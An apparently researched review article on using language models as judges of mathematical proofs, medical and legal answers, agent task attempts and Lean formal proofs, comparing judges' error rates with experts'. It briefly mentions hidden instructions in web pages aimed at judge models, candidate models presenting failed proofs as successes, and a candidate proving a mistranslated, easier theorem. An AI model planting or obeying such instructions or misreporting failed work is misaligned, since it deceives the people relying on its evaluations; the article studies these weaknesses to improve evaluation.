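The wording of the prompt affected every model's results. A prompt that required a strict check of each step lowered the balanced accuracy of GPT-5.2 by as much as 27.3 points, mostly by making the model reject correct proofs. Naik and colleagues suggest that a judge working step by step may miss a later part of the proof that resolves an apparent gap.

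With a strict prompt, a model can still find errors that it misses with a general one. The researchers had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, search for prompts that would help GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, find the errors in 140 flawed proofs. The model found the right error in 137 of the proofs with at least one of 12 prompts, but in only 108 with the strictest prompt alone. The researchers identified the right error using notes by GPT-5 mini, which had been given the reference solution and grading rubric. They checked 15 of these notes themselves.

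A test that used all 12 prompts and rejected a proof after a single objection would reject too many correct proofs. Naik and colleagues therefore developed another set, with five runs of a general prompt and one run each of seven specialized prompts, and accepted a proof if at least 8 of the 12 verdicts were favourable. On one collection, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%, above both Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. The share of proofs on which the model's verdict stayed the same rose from 76.8% to 92.0%.

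The comparison shows that an open model can match a leading one with more work per proof. Twelve calls to a small model may cost less than one call to a large model, depending on their prices and how long they reason. However, the commercial models used only one prompt at a time, so the open model might not win if they all had the same help.

### Choosing among several proofs

A judge that makes many mistakes can still help a model produce better proofs. o4-mini wrote eight proofs for each of 60 problems in the Open Proof Corpus, and experts graded all of them. The experts did not see o4-mini's lists of possible flaws, because o4-mini was also the judge. A proof chosen at random was correct 26% of the time.

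When o4-mini labelled each proof right or wrong and picked one it had labelled right, the success rate rose to about 36%. Grading the proofs from 0 to 7 and picking the highest grade worked about equally well. Comparing the proofs in pairs worked better. A full tournament, which compares every proof with every other, reached 47%, and a knockout tournament scored about three percentage points lower. With eight proofs, the full tournament takes 28 comparisons and the knockout takes 7.

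A judge that accepts several of the eight proofs has no basis for choosing among them, while in a pairwise comparison it can pick the more convincing one. But the winner of a tournament was still wrong more than half of the time. A tournament produces a winner even when all eight proofs are wrong, so someone who needs a correct proof still has to check the result.

### Why precision falls on hard problems

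Someone who uses a judge to find correct proofs needs to know its precision, the share of accepted proofs that are right. Precision depends on the judge's error rates and on how many of the proofs were right to begin with. If t is the share of right proofs, then

precision = t × (1 − false negative rate) / [t × (1 − false negative rate) + (1 − t) × false positive rate]

Suppose a judge accepts 95% of correct proofs and 10% of incorrect ones. If 20 of 100 proofs are correct, it accepts 19 of them and 8 of the 80 incorrect ones, so only 19 of the 27 accepted proofs, or 70%, are correct. The table shows how this percentage changes with the share of correct proofs.

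| Right proofs among 100 | Right proofs accepted | Wrong proofs accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 76 | 2 | 97% |
| 50 | 47.5 | 5 | 90% |
| 20 | 19 | 8 | 70% |
| 5 | 4.75 | 9.5 | 33% |

Differences this large occur in the Open Proof Corpus, where the best model on each competition correctly proved 92% of the Irish Olympiad problems but only 18% of those on the IMO shortlist, from which the organizers choose the IMO problems. With the error rates above, the judge's precision would be 99% on the Irish problems and 68% on the shortlist.

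These error rates are also optimistic, since they correspond to a balanced accuracy of 92.5%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 87.7% in Naik and colleagues' tests. If a judge with 87.7% balanced accuracy made both kinds of error equally often, its precision would be 64% when 20% of the proofs are right. The calculation also assumes that the false positive rate stays the same on harder problems, but it may well rise because errors in a difficult proof can be harder to find.

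In research mathematics, correct proofs may be rare, and checking them takes specialist knowledge. *LemmaBench* (Peyronnet, Gloeckle and Hayat, 2026), for example, takes its problems from recent research papers and explores grading by judge models. Suppose experts checked the proofs a judge had accepted on such problems and found 75% of them correct, so that the judge's precision was 75%. A judge that accepts 95% of correct proofs and 10% of wrong ones would have this precision if 24% of the proofs it read were correct. A judge that accepts 95% of correct proofs and 20% of wrong ones would have the same precision if 39% were correct. Precision alone therefore doesn't show how often a judge accepts wrong proofs or rejects correct ones.

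MathArena now avoids using models to grade research proofs. It earlier tested models on several proof competitions, and in 2025 the official juries of two, the Putnam and the Miklós Schweitzer, graded the models' work. *Beyond Benchmarks* explains that MathArena has since retired these tests because models had become too good at them and might have seen the problems in training. MathArena's research benchmarks instead use final answers, claims known to be false, and formal proofs that a program can check.

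Precision also improves when the models writing the proofs admit that they have failed. In the Open Proof Corpus, models said that they couldn't solve the problem in only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions, and o3 wrote 109 of those. Graders therefore received almost every incorrect solution as a supposed proof. By contrast, GPT-6 Astra never claimed success when MathArena asked it to prove false claims in August 2026. It identified the claim as false in 77 of 168 responses and said that it couldn't find a proof in the other 91.

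Such honesty could help a judge as much as a large improvement in the judge's own accuracy. If a candidate fails on 80 of 100 problems but admits 60 of the failures, the judge would grade only 20 correct proofs and 20 wrong ones. With the error rates in the example, it would accept 19 correct proofs and 2 wrong ones, raising its precision from 70% to 90%.

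## Medicine and law, where experts disagree

Experts who graded competition proofs agreed on about 90% of them. Physicians who grade medical answers agree much less often, on roughly three quarters of their verdicts in one study, even when they use the same criteria. Many judge models agree with physicians about as often as physicians agree with each other, and researchers often cite this as a reason to let the models grade in their place. But these models can still make more mistakes than physicians do, or consistently err in one direction. There is much less evidence from law.

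### How HealthBench splits up a medical answer

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, contains 5,000 health conversations, each ending with a message that the model being tested must answer. Physicians wrote a separate rubric for every conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for errors and harmful advice. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) quotes two examples. An answer earns 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and loses 8 for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed dose.

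The judge sees the conversation, the answer and one criterion at a time, and decides only whether the answer meets it. For a negative criterion, "met" means the answer contains the fault. A program then adds up the points and divides the sum by the highest total an answer could earn.

*JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo et al., 2026) adapts 79 conversations for Japan, including one about acute chest pain that was originally in Brazilian Portuguese. In the adapted version, an answer earns 9 points for telling the user to call 119, Japan's ambulance number. Suppose the only other criteria were 6 points for advising the user not to drive and −8 for suggesting that the user wait for the pain to pass. The answer "Call 119 now and don't drive" would earn 15 of 15 points. If the judge overlooked the phone number, the score would drop to 6 of 15, or 40%.

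A judge can also apply a criterion correctly and still penalize good advice. Of 54 answers to the chest-pain question, six told the user to call an ambulance or go to an emergency department but didn't give the emergency number, so they earned none of the 9 points for that criterion. All 54 answers failed the criterion under a rubric that Hisada and colleagues had translated but not adapted, because it still required Brazilian emergency numbers. One answer from Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.51 with the translated rubric and 0.84 with the adapted one.

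Some of the original HealthBench criteria are wrong. One rubric, for a breastfeeding mother taking an antidepressant, gives 7 points for suggesting that she split or skip a dose when she feels tired. It also deducts 10 points for recommending such a change without first consulting her psychiatrist, so the same advice can meet both criteria. Another rubric gives 10 points for "incorrectly" stating that an unknown herbal mix can't definitely cure migraines, which is correct. More than a third of the problems that Hisada and colleagues fixed during quality control came from HealthBench itself rather than from the translation or differences between countries.

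### GPT-4.1 against the physicians

To test language models as judges for HealthBench, OpenAI collected 60,896 physician grades on 34 criteria that apply to many conversations. GPT-4.1 matched them with a macro-F1 of about 0.71, where random guessing would score about 0.5. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that agreement in HealthBench ranged from 0.572 to 0.706 between models and physicians, and from 0.569 to 0.730 between physicians. When Agnoli and colleagues repeated the test on 3,000 of the graded examples, GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 against the physicians, and the physicians scored 0.681 against each other.

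They then had GPT-4.1 grade Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above the search results, on 41,180 HealthBench criteria. Their coders had no clinical training and could not have graded that many by hand. The rationale for using a model is that if it agrees with a physician as often as a second physician would, replacing the second physician with the model shouldn't make the grades worse.

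That is true if everyone's mistakes are independent. Under that assumption, two physicians who each give the wrong verdict on 14% of criteria will agree on about 76%. A judge will match either physician 76% of the time only if it is also wrong on 14%.

The argument fails if the judge tends to make the same mistakes as the physicians. A judge that agrees with each physician 76% of the time must be wrong on 24% of the criteria if it repeats half of each physician's mistakes, but on only 10% if it repeats none. Either way, the judge would look as good as a physician when measured by agreement.

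Li and colleagues describe a related danger, which they call shared ignorance. A judge and a candidate that learned from the same text may have the same gaps in knowledge, so the judge accepts the candidate's errors. Of the 49 studies of judge models in healthcare that they reviewed, 36 used a GPT model as the judge, and 36 did no testing for bias. The review doesn't measure how often shared ignorance leads to wrong verdicts. The usual comparison with physicians would reveal the errors that the physicians catch.

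The same review confuses disagreement with error. It proposes allowing grading systems for low-risk uses, such as research, to be wrong up to 30% of the time, because HealthBench's physicians disagreed on about 27% of verdicts. But if two physicians made mistakes independently and disagreed on 27% of verdicts, each would be wrong on only about 16%. A system that was wrong 30% of the time would make almost twice as many mistakes as either physician.

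Some disagreements are differences of opinion rather than mistakes. A physician who misjudges whether an answer mentions 119 has overlooked something, but whether the answer uses "overly technical terms", another of the criteria, is partly a matter of opinion. On criteria like that, agreement with physicians may be the best available standard, though it measures something closer to preference than to correctness.

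### The same score with different mistakes

*ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares physicians' verdicts on a much larger scale. The benchmark has 2,500 medical cases in Chinese, each with 30 yes-or-no criteria. Two groups of physicians separately graded eleven models' answers to 250 of the cases, which gave 82,500 matched pairs of verdicts. The first group had 90 physicians, 80 of them residents (physicians still in specialist training). The 45 physicians in the second group were more senior.

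Agreement between the groups depended on which model had written the answers. Macro-F1 averaged 0.772 over the eleven models, and was 0.837 for answers by DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.706 for answers by Kimi K2.5. The groups often disagreed about plausible answers that left something important implicit, such as when to seek emergency care.

GPT-5.1 marked only 36.9% of the criteria as met, while the first group marked 51.0% and the second 54.3%. It still scored 0.779 against the first group and 0.738 against the second, which by the usual argument means it grades about as well as a physician. The error rates in the table follow from the shares marked as met and the macro-F1 scores, and they treat the first group's labels as correct.

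| | GPT-5.1 | Second group of physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 | 0.779 | 0.772 |
| Criteria marked as met | 36.9% | 54.3% |
| Rejected, among criteria the first group marked as met | 35% | 19% |
| Accepted, among criteria the first group marked as not met | 8% | 27% |

The physicians' disagreements went in both directions and largely cancelled out. GPT-5.1's disagreements were mostly rejections, so it would score the average answer 14 to 17 points lower than the physicians would. A bias like this matters more for reporting how good candidates' answers are than for ranking the candidates. Agnoli and colleagues found that AI Overviews earned 38.2% of the available points. GPT-4.1 may not be as strict as GPT-5.1, but its macro-F1 can't show whether physicians would have awarded more or fewer points than it did.

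Zheng and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on physicians' verdicts. It scored 0.844 against the first group and 0.808 against the second, so it agreed with each group more than the groups agreed with each other. This is possible because individual physicians occasionally make mistakes, while a model trained on thousands of their verdicts learns what they usually decide. It would also learn any mistake that most of them make. The test answers came from models whose answers were not in the training data, but both sets of answers were probably to the same 250 cases, so the judge may already have learned how these physicians applied the criteria.

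All three judges in the study, including Qwen3-8B before training, agreed more with the group made up mostly of residents. If the senior physicians' labels are more accurate, each judge's lower score is the better measure of its accuracy.

### Scoring judges against adjudicated labels

Researchers can resolve physicians' disagreements before scoring a judge against their labels, as Hisada and colleagues did for their Japanese version of HealthBench. Two physicians independently decided whether an answer met each criterion of a case. They agreed on 75.6% of the 911 criteria whose wording they had both left unchanged, with a macro-F1 of 0.756 and a kappa of 0.51. A group that included physicians then resolved the disagreements, producing 997 adjudicated labels.

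All nine judge configurations scored above 0.756 against these labels. The table shows six of them. The last column is the average difference between the judge's score for an answer and the score based on the adjudicated labels.

| Judge | Macro-F1 | Average error in an answer's score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, without reasoning | 0.851 | −5 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.850 | −9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, default setting | 0.847 | −13 |
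| Qwen3.8-27B, medium reasoning | 0.825 | −8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without reasoning | 0.824 | −19 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.795 | −22 |

Every judge was too strict on average, and the judge with the lowest macro-F1 had the largest bias. Reasoning before the verdict made Qwen3.8-27B slightly worse, although it greatly helped judges of code.

The judges' advantage over the physicians comes partly from how each group was scored. The physicians' score of 0.756 comes from comparing one physician with another, so it reflects the mistakes of both. The judges were compared with the adjudicated labels, so their scores reflect their own mistakes and the few that remain in those labels. Against the same labels, the first physician of each pair scored 0.858 and the second 0.898, both higher than any judge.

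That comparison is unfair in the other direction, because the physicians helped make the labels. About half of the criteria were met, so macro-F1 is nearly the same as the percentage of matching verdicts. The first physician therefore differed from the final labels on about 14.2% of the criteria and the second on 10.2%. These add up to 24.4%, the share on which the two physicians disagreed. This is what one would expect if the group sided with one physician in every dispute and kept every label they agreed on. In that case the two physicians' scores must average 0.878, however accurate they are, and any mistake they both made is still in the labels.

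A fairer comparison would be with a third physician who had no part in the labelling. If all physicians err independently and equally often, 75.6% agreement means each is wrong on about 14% of the criteria. The third physician would then score about 0.84 if the group resolved every dispute correctly, and about 0.82 if it got 14% of the disputes wrong. On that estimate, the best judges are about as good as a physician, and GPT-6.1 Sol is somewhat worse. But if physicians tend to make the same mistakes, the third physician would match the labels more often, and the judges would need higher scores to be as good as a physician.

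Hisada and colleagues also tested judges on the original, unadjudicated HealthBench labels for 52 of the conversations. The judges scored 0.667 to 0.674, below the 0.728 that the physicians scored against each other, although judges had come out ahead of physicians on the other test. The two tests also differed in language, rubrics and answers, so the change in labels may not be the only reason the results differed.

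### Medical questions with reference answers

Model judges and experts often agree more on tasks that leave less room for opinion. In the studies that Li and colleagues reviewed, agreement was 0.82 to 0.93 on structured tasks, such as checking clinical documents, and 0.47 to 0.71 on complex reasoning, which includes diagnosis and medication safety. However, the review elsewhere gives a range of up to 0.90 for diagnosis alone.

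These ranges show a tendency at most, because they combine different measures. The 0.47, for example, is an intraclass correlation, which measures agreement on numerical ratings. It comes from MedHELM, a set of medical tests, where the clinicians reached only 0.43 with each other. Many of the studies also had few experts to compare with, as 13 of the 49 used none and the rest used a median of three.

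Experts have much less room to disagree when they mark against a reference answer. Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, turned multiple-choice questions from Polish medical examinations into open questions and had four models answer them. Six medical experts marked the answers right or wrong using the official answers. Each expert marked 200 answers, including 15 that all six received. The researchers removed one expert whose verdicts on those 15 stood out. The other five agreed almost perfectly on the shared answers, with a kappa of 0.921 (in a version for more than two labellers).

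The judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reached a kappa of 0.649 with the experts on 743 answers. The published counts imply that it matched their verdict on about 84% of them. It accepted about 16% of the answers the experts had rejected, and rejected about 15% of those they had accepted.

A kappa of 0.649 is well above the 0.51 between the Japanese physicians and far below the 0.921 between the Polish experts. By the standard of expert agreement, the same score would succeed on the Japanese criteria and fail on the Polish questions. The 0.921 comes from only 15 answers and excludes the expert who disagreed most, so the true gap may be smaller, but it is unlikely to disappear.

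A senior physician examined 74 answers on which seven OpenAI and Anthropic models had agreed on a verdict and one expert had disagreed, to find out what the disagreements were about. Three of the official answers turned out to be inconsistent with current medical knowledge. The table excludes these three cases and those of the removed expert, leaving 43. Some answers appear in more than one row.

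| What the senior physician found | Answers | Accepted by the expert |
|---|---|---|
| An error in unnecessary extra content | 14 | 0 |
| A medical term that doesn't exist | 11 | 1 |
| A valid answer to another reading of the question | 7 | 7 |
| Less detail than the official answer | 7 | 3 |
| A misspelled medical term | 7 | 0 |
| A real medical term used wrongly | 2 | 0 |

The seven judges gave the opposite verdict every time, accepting all 14 answers with errors in the extra content. They seem to have checked only for the official answer. An answer that named the right drug but added a dangerous dose could pass this way.

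They also rejected all seven answers that were valid under another reading of the question. For instance, some of the original questions asked which of several statements was false. Without the list of options, a candidate could only make up its own false statement, which was reasonable but didn't match the answer key.

Because the researchers selected these cases for disagreement, the counts show what kinds of mistakes judges make but not how often they make them. All seven judges made the same mistakes, so adding more judges won't always help. Lasik and colleagues suggest giving judges explicit instructions for such cases. An instruction to reject any answer with a significant medical error, wherever it appears, would address the largest group in the table.

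### Two small legal studies

Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, gave three models the entrance examination for Poland's National Board of Appeal, which decides disputes over public contracts. The models were GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a Polish open model with 11 billion parameters. The official committee graded their work, and none of them passed the written part, which requires candidates to draft a judgment on a fictional case.

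GPT-4o then graded the judgments on eight criteria taken from the committee's documents. Of the 100 points, up to 30 were for citing laws that exist and apply, up to 30 for reasoning from the facts, and up to 20 for structure. Karp and colleagues report that GPT-4o's grades often differed from the committee's. GPT-4o received only the criteria and the text, so it had only its training in Polish procurement law to rely on when detecting invented or misapplied provisions.

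The paper's title goes further than its experiment can support. The experiment tested one 2024 model as a judge of three candidates' work, with human grades from a single committee. A second committee might also have disagreed with the first. The researchers' stronger argument for caution is that law requires decisions to be "always correct" and not just "correct on average".

Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, studied cases from the European Court of Human Rights. They first found that labels based on court records can be badly wrong. An earlier dataset listed 5,263 cases as ones where the court found no violation, but the court had made that finding in only 1,143 of them. It had declared most of the others inadmissible and never decided them on their merits. Some were violations that a keyword search had missed.

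The researchers then tested judges on a narrower question than whether a legal answer is right. For each of ten cases, two automatic methods and one legal expert picked out passages that pointed to a violation. A second expert read the 30 sets of passages and decided whether each set supported a finding of violation and whether it was enough to establish one. Many of the automatic extracts were fragments such as "stated that, based", and the second expert found most of them neither supportive nor sufficient.

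Three open models released in 2023 and 2024 answered the same two questions. Their kappas with the second expert ranged from −0.23 to 0.40, depending on the model and prompt. Llama 3.1 70B had the highest, with a margin of error from 0.05 to 0.71, while Mixtral 8x7B and Gemma 2 27B agreed with the expert no more than chance could explain. Namazov and colleagues conclude that open models are not yet reliable enough for this work, which is fair for these three. But only one expert judged the passages, so we don't know whether another lawyer would have agreed with that expert more often than Llama did.

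## Judges that can search the web and run code

When GPT-4o graded the Polish legal judgments, it had to spot invented laws from memory. With a search engine, it could have looked them up. Similarly, a judge that can run code doesn't have to predict what a program prints. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave such tools to judges based on GPT-4o and older OpenAI models. The tools helped a lot with hard programs, and with factual texts when the judge otherwise had only minimal instructions. They made little difference on a set of tricky word problems. In more recent tests, judges did considerably better when they could inspect the files or web pages behind an answer. Some mathematical proofs can now be checked by a program instead of a judge.

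### From two answers to a verdict

The system built by Findeis and colleagues, a team at the University of Cambridge and Apple, compares two answers to the same request.

1. A model reads each answer and fills in a short form. Does the text contain facts that a web search could check? Would it help to run code? Is there arithmetic that needs careful checking?
2. The system runs every tool that the form calls for. The fact checker works like SAFE, without the relevance check, and returns a list of claims marked true or false. The code tool can write tests for a program and run them. The mathematics tool runs code to check calculations.
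3. A model reads the request, both answers and the tools' findings, and picks the better answer.
4. If no tool seems useful for either answer, the system skips steps 2 and 3 and uses the verdict of an ordinary judge. If a tool seems useful for only one answer, the system chooses at random between the ordinary judge and the tools.

The model in step 3 doesn't have to follow the tools' results. It can overlook a failed test, and it can't assess how thorough the code tool was because it receives only that tool's final conclusion.

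The researchers compared the system with several ordinary judges. The simplest prompted GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 Turbo to select the better text. Another used the much longer Arena-Hard prompt, which has GPT-4o write its own answer first.

### Three new sets of pairs

Each set pairs a right answer with a wrong one.

| Pairs | Right answer | Wrong answer | Ordinary judges | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
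| 100 factual texts (LongFact) | Text by GPT-4o mini | Similar text by GPT-4o mini with one to three planted errors | 63% (GPT-4o, simple prompt), 78% (GPT-4o, Arena-Hard prompt) | 80–81% |
| 310 contest programs (APPS) | Existing solution | Program by GPT-4 that failed | 26–42% | About 71% |
| 116 school word problems (GSM8K) | Solution from the answer key | GPT-4o's wrong solution | Mixed, with the Arena-Hard prompt best | About 56% |

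The system fell back on an ordinary judge for only about 2% of the pairs of factual texts, so the choice of that judge barely changed its score. The tools therefore seem to add either 18 points or 2, depending on which judge the system is compared with. A better prompt added 15 points without any web searches. With 100 pairs, the margin of error is about eight points, too wide to separate 78% from 81%.

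Three human annotators also compared the texts. They called 18% of the pairs a tie and matched the labels on 76.8% of the rest. The judges had to choose every time. If the annotators had guessed at random on each tie, they would have matched about 72% of all the labels.

Some of the labels may be wrong. In one pair, about the Leaning Tower of Pisa, the "wrong" text gives the tower nine storeys and the "right" text correctly gives it eight. But the "right" text also dates the last bell to 1377, although the largest bell is from the 1650s. The researchers corrected errors they noticed in the "right" texts but did not check every claim, so a judge that looked up everything could have had good reason to disagree with some labels.

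**Programs.** The ordinary judges scored 26% to 42%, well below chance, so something must have drawn them towards the wrong programs, and style is a likely cause. All the right programs were existing solutions, while GPT-4 wrote all the wrong ones. JudgeBench removes this cue by having one model write both answers. Findeis and colleagues suggest that the judges, which were also OpenAI models, may have favoured writing like their own. Contest solutions can also look untidy next to a chatbot's code.

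This makes the benefit of running code look larger than it would be on fairer pairs. With the Arena-Hard prompt, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 38% to 72% when it got the tools. It would have reached 50% by ignoring style and guessing at random, so up to 12 of the 34 points gained could come from losing a style bias. The other 22 are harder to explain unless the tools found real faults.

**Word problems.** Running code may not help a judge when the dispute is over what a question means. In one problem, Carlos spends $90 on planting a lemon tree. Each year he sells 7 lemons for $1.50 each and spends $3 on water and feed. The question is how many years it will take before he starts earning money. He makes $7.50 a year, so he recovers the $90 after 12 years. GPT-4o answered 12, but the answer key says 13, the first year with a profit. A program would confirm that 90 / 7.5 = 12, but both solutions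 already contain that calculation.

Such cases are probably overrepresented, because the researchers kept only the problems that GPT-4o had failed. Like the finance judges, GPT-4o was also judging answers to problems it couldn't solve. With 116 pairs, 56% is not clearly better than guessing. The researchers found two wrong labels by comparing the set with publicly reported errors in GSM8K, then solved the remaining problems themselves and found no others. On both problems, the tool-using judges had consistently preferred GPT-4o's correct answer and were marked wrong for it.

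The mathematics tool looks much better on RewardMATH, whose 483 problems were not selected for GPT-4o's failures. The tools raised GPT-4o's score there from 75.4% to 92.8% with the simple prompt and from 87.9% to 92.6% with the Arena-Hard prompt.

### When tools made judges worse

Judges based on GPT-4-class models scored above 97% on RewardBench's easy programming pairs without tools. Adding the tools lowered scores by up to nine points. Findeis and colleagues suspect that running the code introduced new errors. A judge that is almost always right has few errors for a test to fix, and a faulty test can turn a correct verdict into a wrong one.

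They also tried the system on RewardBench's chat and safety pairs, for which they had built no tools. It used the ordinary judge on 74% of these, and scores fell by less than two points. To see what went wrong on the rest, the researchers examined 30 pairs where the system had used a tool and chosen the wrong answer. In 9 cases it had picked an unsuitable tool. For example, it fact-checked two replies to a dangerous request and chose the more accurate one, when it should have chosen the reply that refused. In 18 cases the ordinary judge was also wrong, so the tool had only failed to help. None of the 30 pairs came from the three new sets, so the reasons for the mistakes there can't be inferred from this review.

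The fixed sequence of steps also mattered. Simply giving GPT-4o a search engine and a code interpreter did not noticeably improve its scores on any of the four datasets tested. With the Arena-Hard prompt, the model often stopped giving its verdict in the required format.

These scores come from older models. Newer judges, such as those in Farrag's study, make far fewer mistakes on short programs, even without running them. Researchers also let the judge make more of the decisions. In *Beyond Output Correctness* (2026), a judge that evaluates the reasoning behind a program decides when to search, for instance to find out how a library function behaves.

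### Checking what an agent did

Tools should help most when the text lacks the evidence a judge needs. For example, the best way to check an AI agent's claim that it has tidied a folder is to open the folder. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 516 attempts by AI agents at 155 tasks, which involved web research, files, databases and office software. For the tasks on a computer, the researchers restored the files, database or desktop to the state in which the agent had left it, so that a judge with tools could inspect it. For web research, a judge with tools could open the cited pages. Judges without tools had only the written record of each attempt.

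The table gives averages over seven groups of tasks. The last row is calculated from the published error rates.

| Judge | False positive rate | False negative rate | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, no tools | 37% | 42% | 61% | 59% |
| GPT-5 mini, with tools | 26% | 29% | 73% | 72% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no tools | 38% | 33% | 65% | 64% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, with tools | 34% | 15% | 75% | 77% |
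| Accepting every attempt | 100% | 0% | 50% | About 67% |

With tools, both judges gained about 13 points in F1, the measure that Shi and colleagues emphasize. But F1 for the label "right" favors lenient judges, and without tools both models scored below a judge that accepts everything. The error rates are more informative. Tools halved the share of successful attempts that DeepSeek rejected, but it still accepted a third of the failed ones, including 57% of those on database tasks.

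DeepSeek rarely chose the wrong tool. In 40% to 67% of its mistakes, depending on the group of tasks, it misread what a tool returned. Most of its other mistakes came from faulty reasoning about good evidence. In one case, an agent had to move all files with duplicate content into a new folder. The judge compared the files and found that the agent had left one copy of each behind. The instructions were intended to cover every copy. The judge identified this as a possible reading, but called the agent's interpretation "defensible" and accepted the result.

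A stronger model can partly make up for missing tools. Gemini 3 Pro reached an average F1 of 75% without tools, higher than GPT-5 mini with them. Tools also lowered some scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 70% to 63% on file tasks when it used them.

The benefit is less consistent when the judge only has to compare two finished answers. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) collects results for five judges that use tools or combine several checks, and for three that only reason. Nearly all are small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. TIR-Judge, the best of the five, scored 83.7% on RM-Bench, where the top reasoning-only judge scored 73.9%. On JudgeBench it scored 66.7%, slightly below the top reasoning-only judge at 67.7%. The judges differ in their training as well as their tools, so these gaps don't measure the effect of tools alone. The survey also describes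 new risks, such as web pages that contain hidden instructions for the judge.

### Three newer judges with the same tool

MathArena used three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, to grade proofs for the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Each model used a rubric and could run code to check algebra and calculations. If their grades were close, the lowest counted. Otherwise they saw each other's assessments and graded again. People then reviewed every grade. The table shows the share of points that three of the candidates received.

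| Candidate | After human review | Judges combined | GPT-5.4 as judge | Claude as judge | Gemini as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 95.2% | 95.8% | 95.8% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% | 73.8% | 74.4% | 80.4% | 85.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 46.4% | 47.0% | 58.9% | 66.1% |

All three judges could run code, but Gemini graded Claude's proofs 19 points above the reviewed score, while GPT-5.4 matched it exactly. Running code can confirm a proof's calculations, but the judge still has to notice when an argument is missing.

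The reviewers did not work independently of the judges, because they read the judges' explanations. On the two geometry problems, they also assumed that the three judges had together found every flaw, so the final grades would not reflect a flaw that all three missed. Dekoninck and colleagues did not grade the same proofs without code, so the effect of running code is unknown. None of the studies described here compares the strongest models of late 2026 with and without tools.

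### Letting a program check the proof

In all these systems, a model still gives the verdict, but in ArXivLean, MathArena's benchmark of formal proofs, a program called Comparator does. Lean is a language for writing mathematics so precisely that a computer can check every step. Candidates receive a theorem from a recent research paper, both in words and in Lean, and must write a proof in Lean. Comparator checks the proof and confirms that the candidate hasn't changed the theorem. It would immediately catch a reversed inequality like the one in DeepSeek-R1's proof.

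People still have to check that the Lean version of the theorem means the same as the original. One question from June 2026 concerns "kissing arrangements", in which equal spheres all touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. The theorem states that in 12 dimensions there are infinitely many arrangements of 840 spheres, no two with the same shape. If the Lean version only required the arrangements to be different, a candidate could rotate one known arrangement by ever smaller angles to get infinitely many. Comparator would rightly accept the proof, but the candidate would have proved something far easier than the paper's theorem.

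A mistranslation can also make a true theorem impossible to prove. This statement looks obvious:

```lean
theorem equal_of_sub_zero (a b : Nat) (h : a - b = 0) : a = b
```

The statement to be proved is that if a − b = 0, then a = b, where a and b are of type `Nat`, the natural numbers. These have no negatives, so Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0. The statement is therefore false for a = 3 and b = 5, and every candidate would fail, however good at mathematics.

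For the September edition, GPT-6 Astra prepared the questions, and one of the researchers, who had experience with Lean, compared each formal statement with the claim in the paper. An expert has to do this only once per theorem, so if ten candidates attempt all 53 theorems, the expert checks 53 statements instead of reading up to 530 proofs.

Claude Opus 5.5 proved 47.2% of the September theorems, Gemini 4 Argon 39.6% and GPT-6.1 Sol 35.8%, with margins of error of about 13 points. GPT-6.1 Sol got 91.5% of the final answers right in that month's ArXivMath. The two benchmarks use different questions, so the gap between GPT-6.1 Sol's scores doesn't mean that most of its correct answers rested on bad reasoning. A model also fails a theorem if it has a valid argument in words but can't write it in Lean.

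Formal checking also limits which theorems a benchmark can include. The reviewer kept only those whose proofs people could reasonably write in Lean, because without this selection the models scored close to zero. No model proved one theorem in the March edition, about routes that visit every point of a network exactly once. Its original proof takes up most of a 17-page paper and relies on recent results that Lean's main library doesn't contain, so a model following it would have had to formalize those results first.
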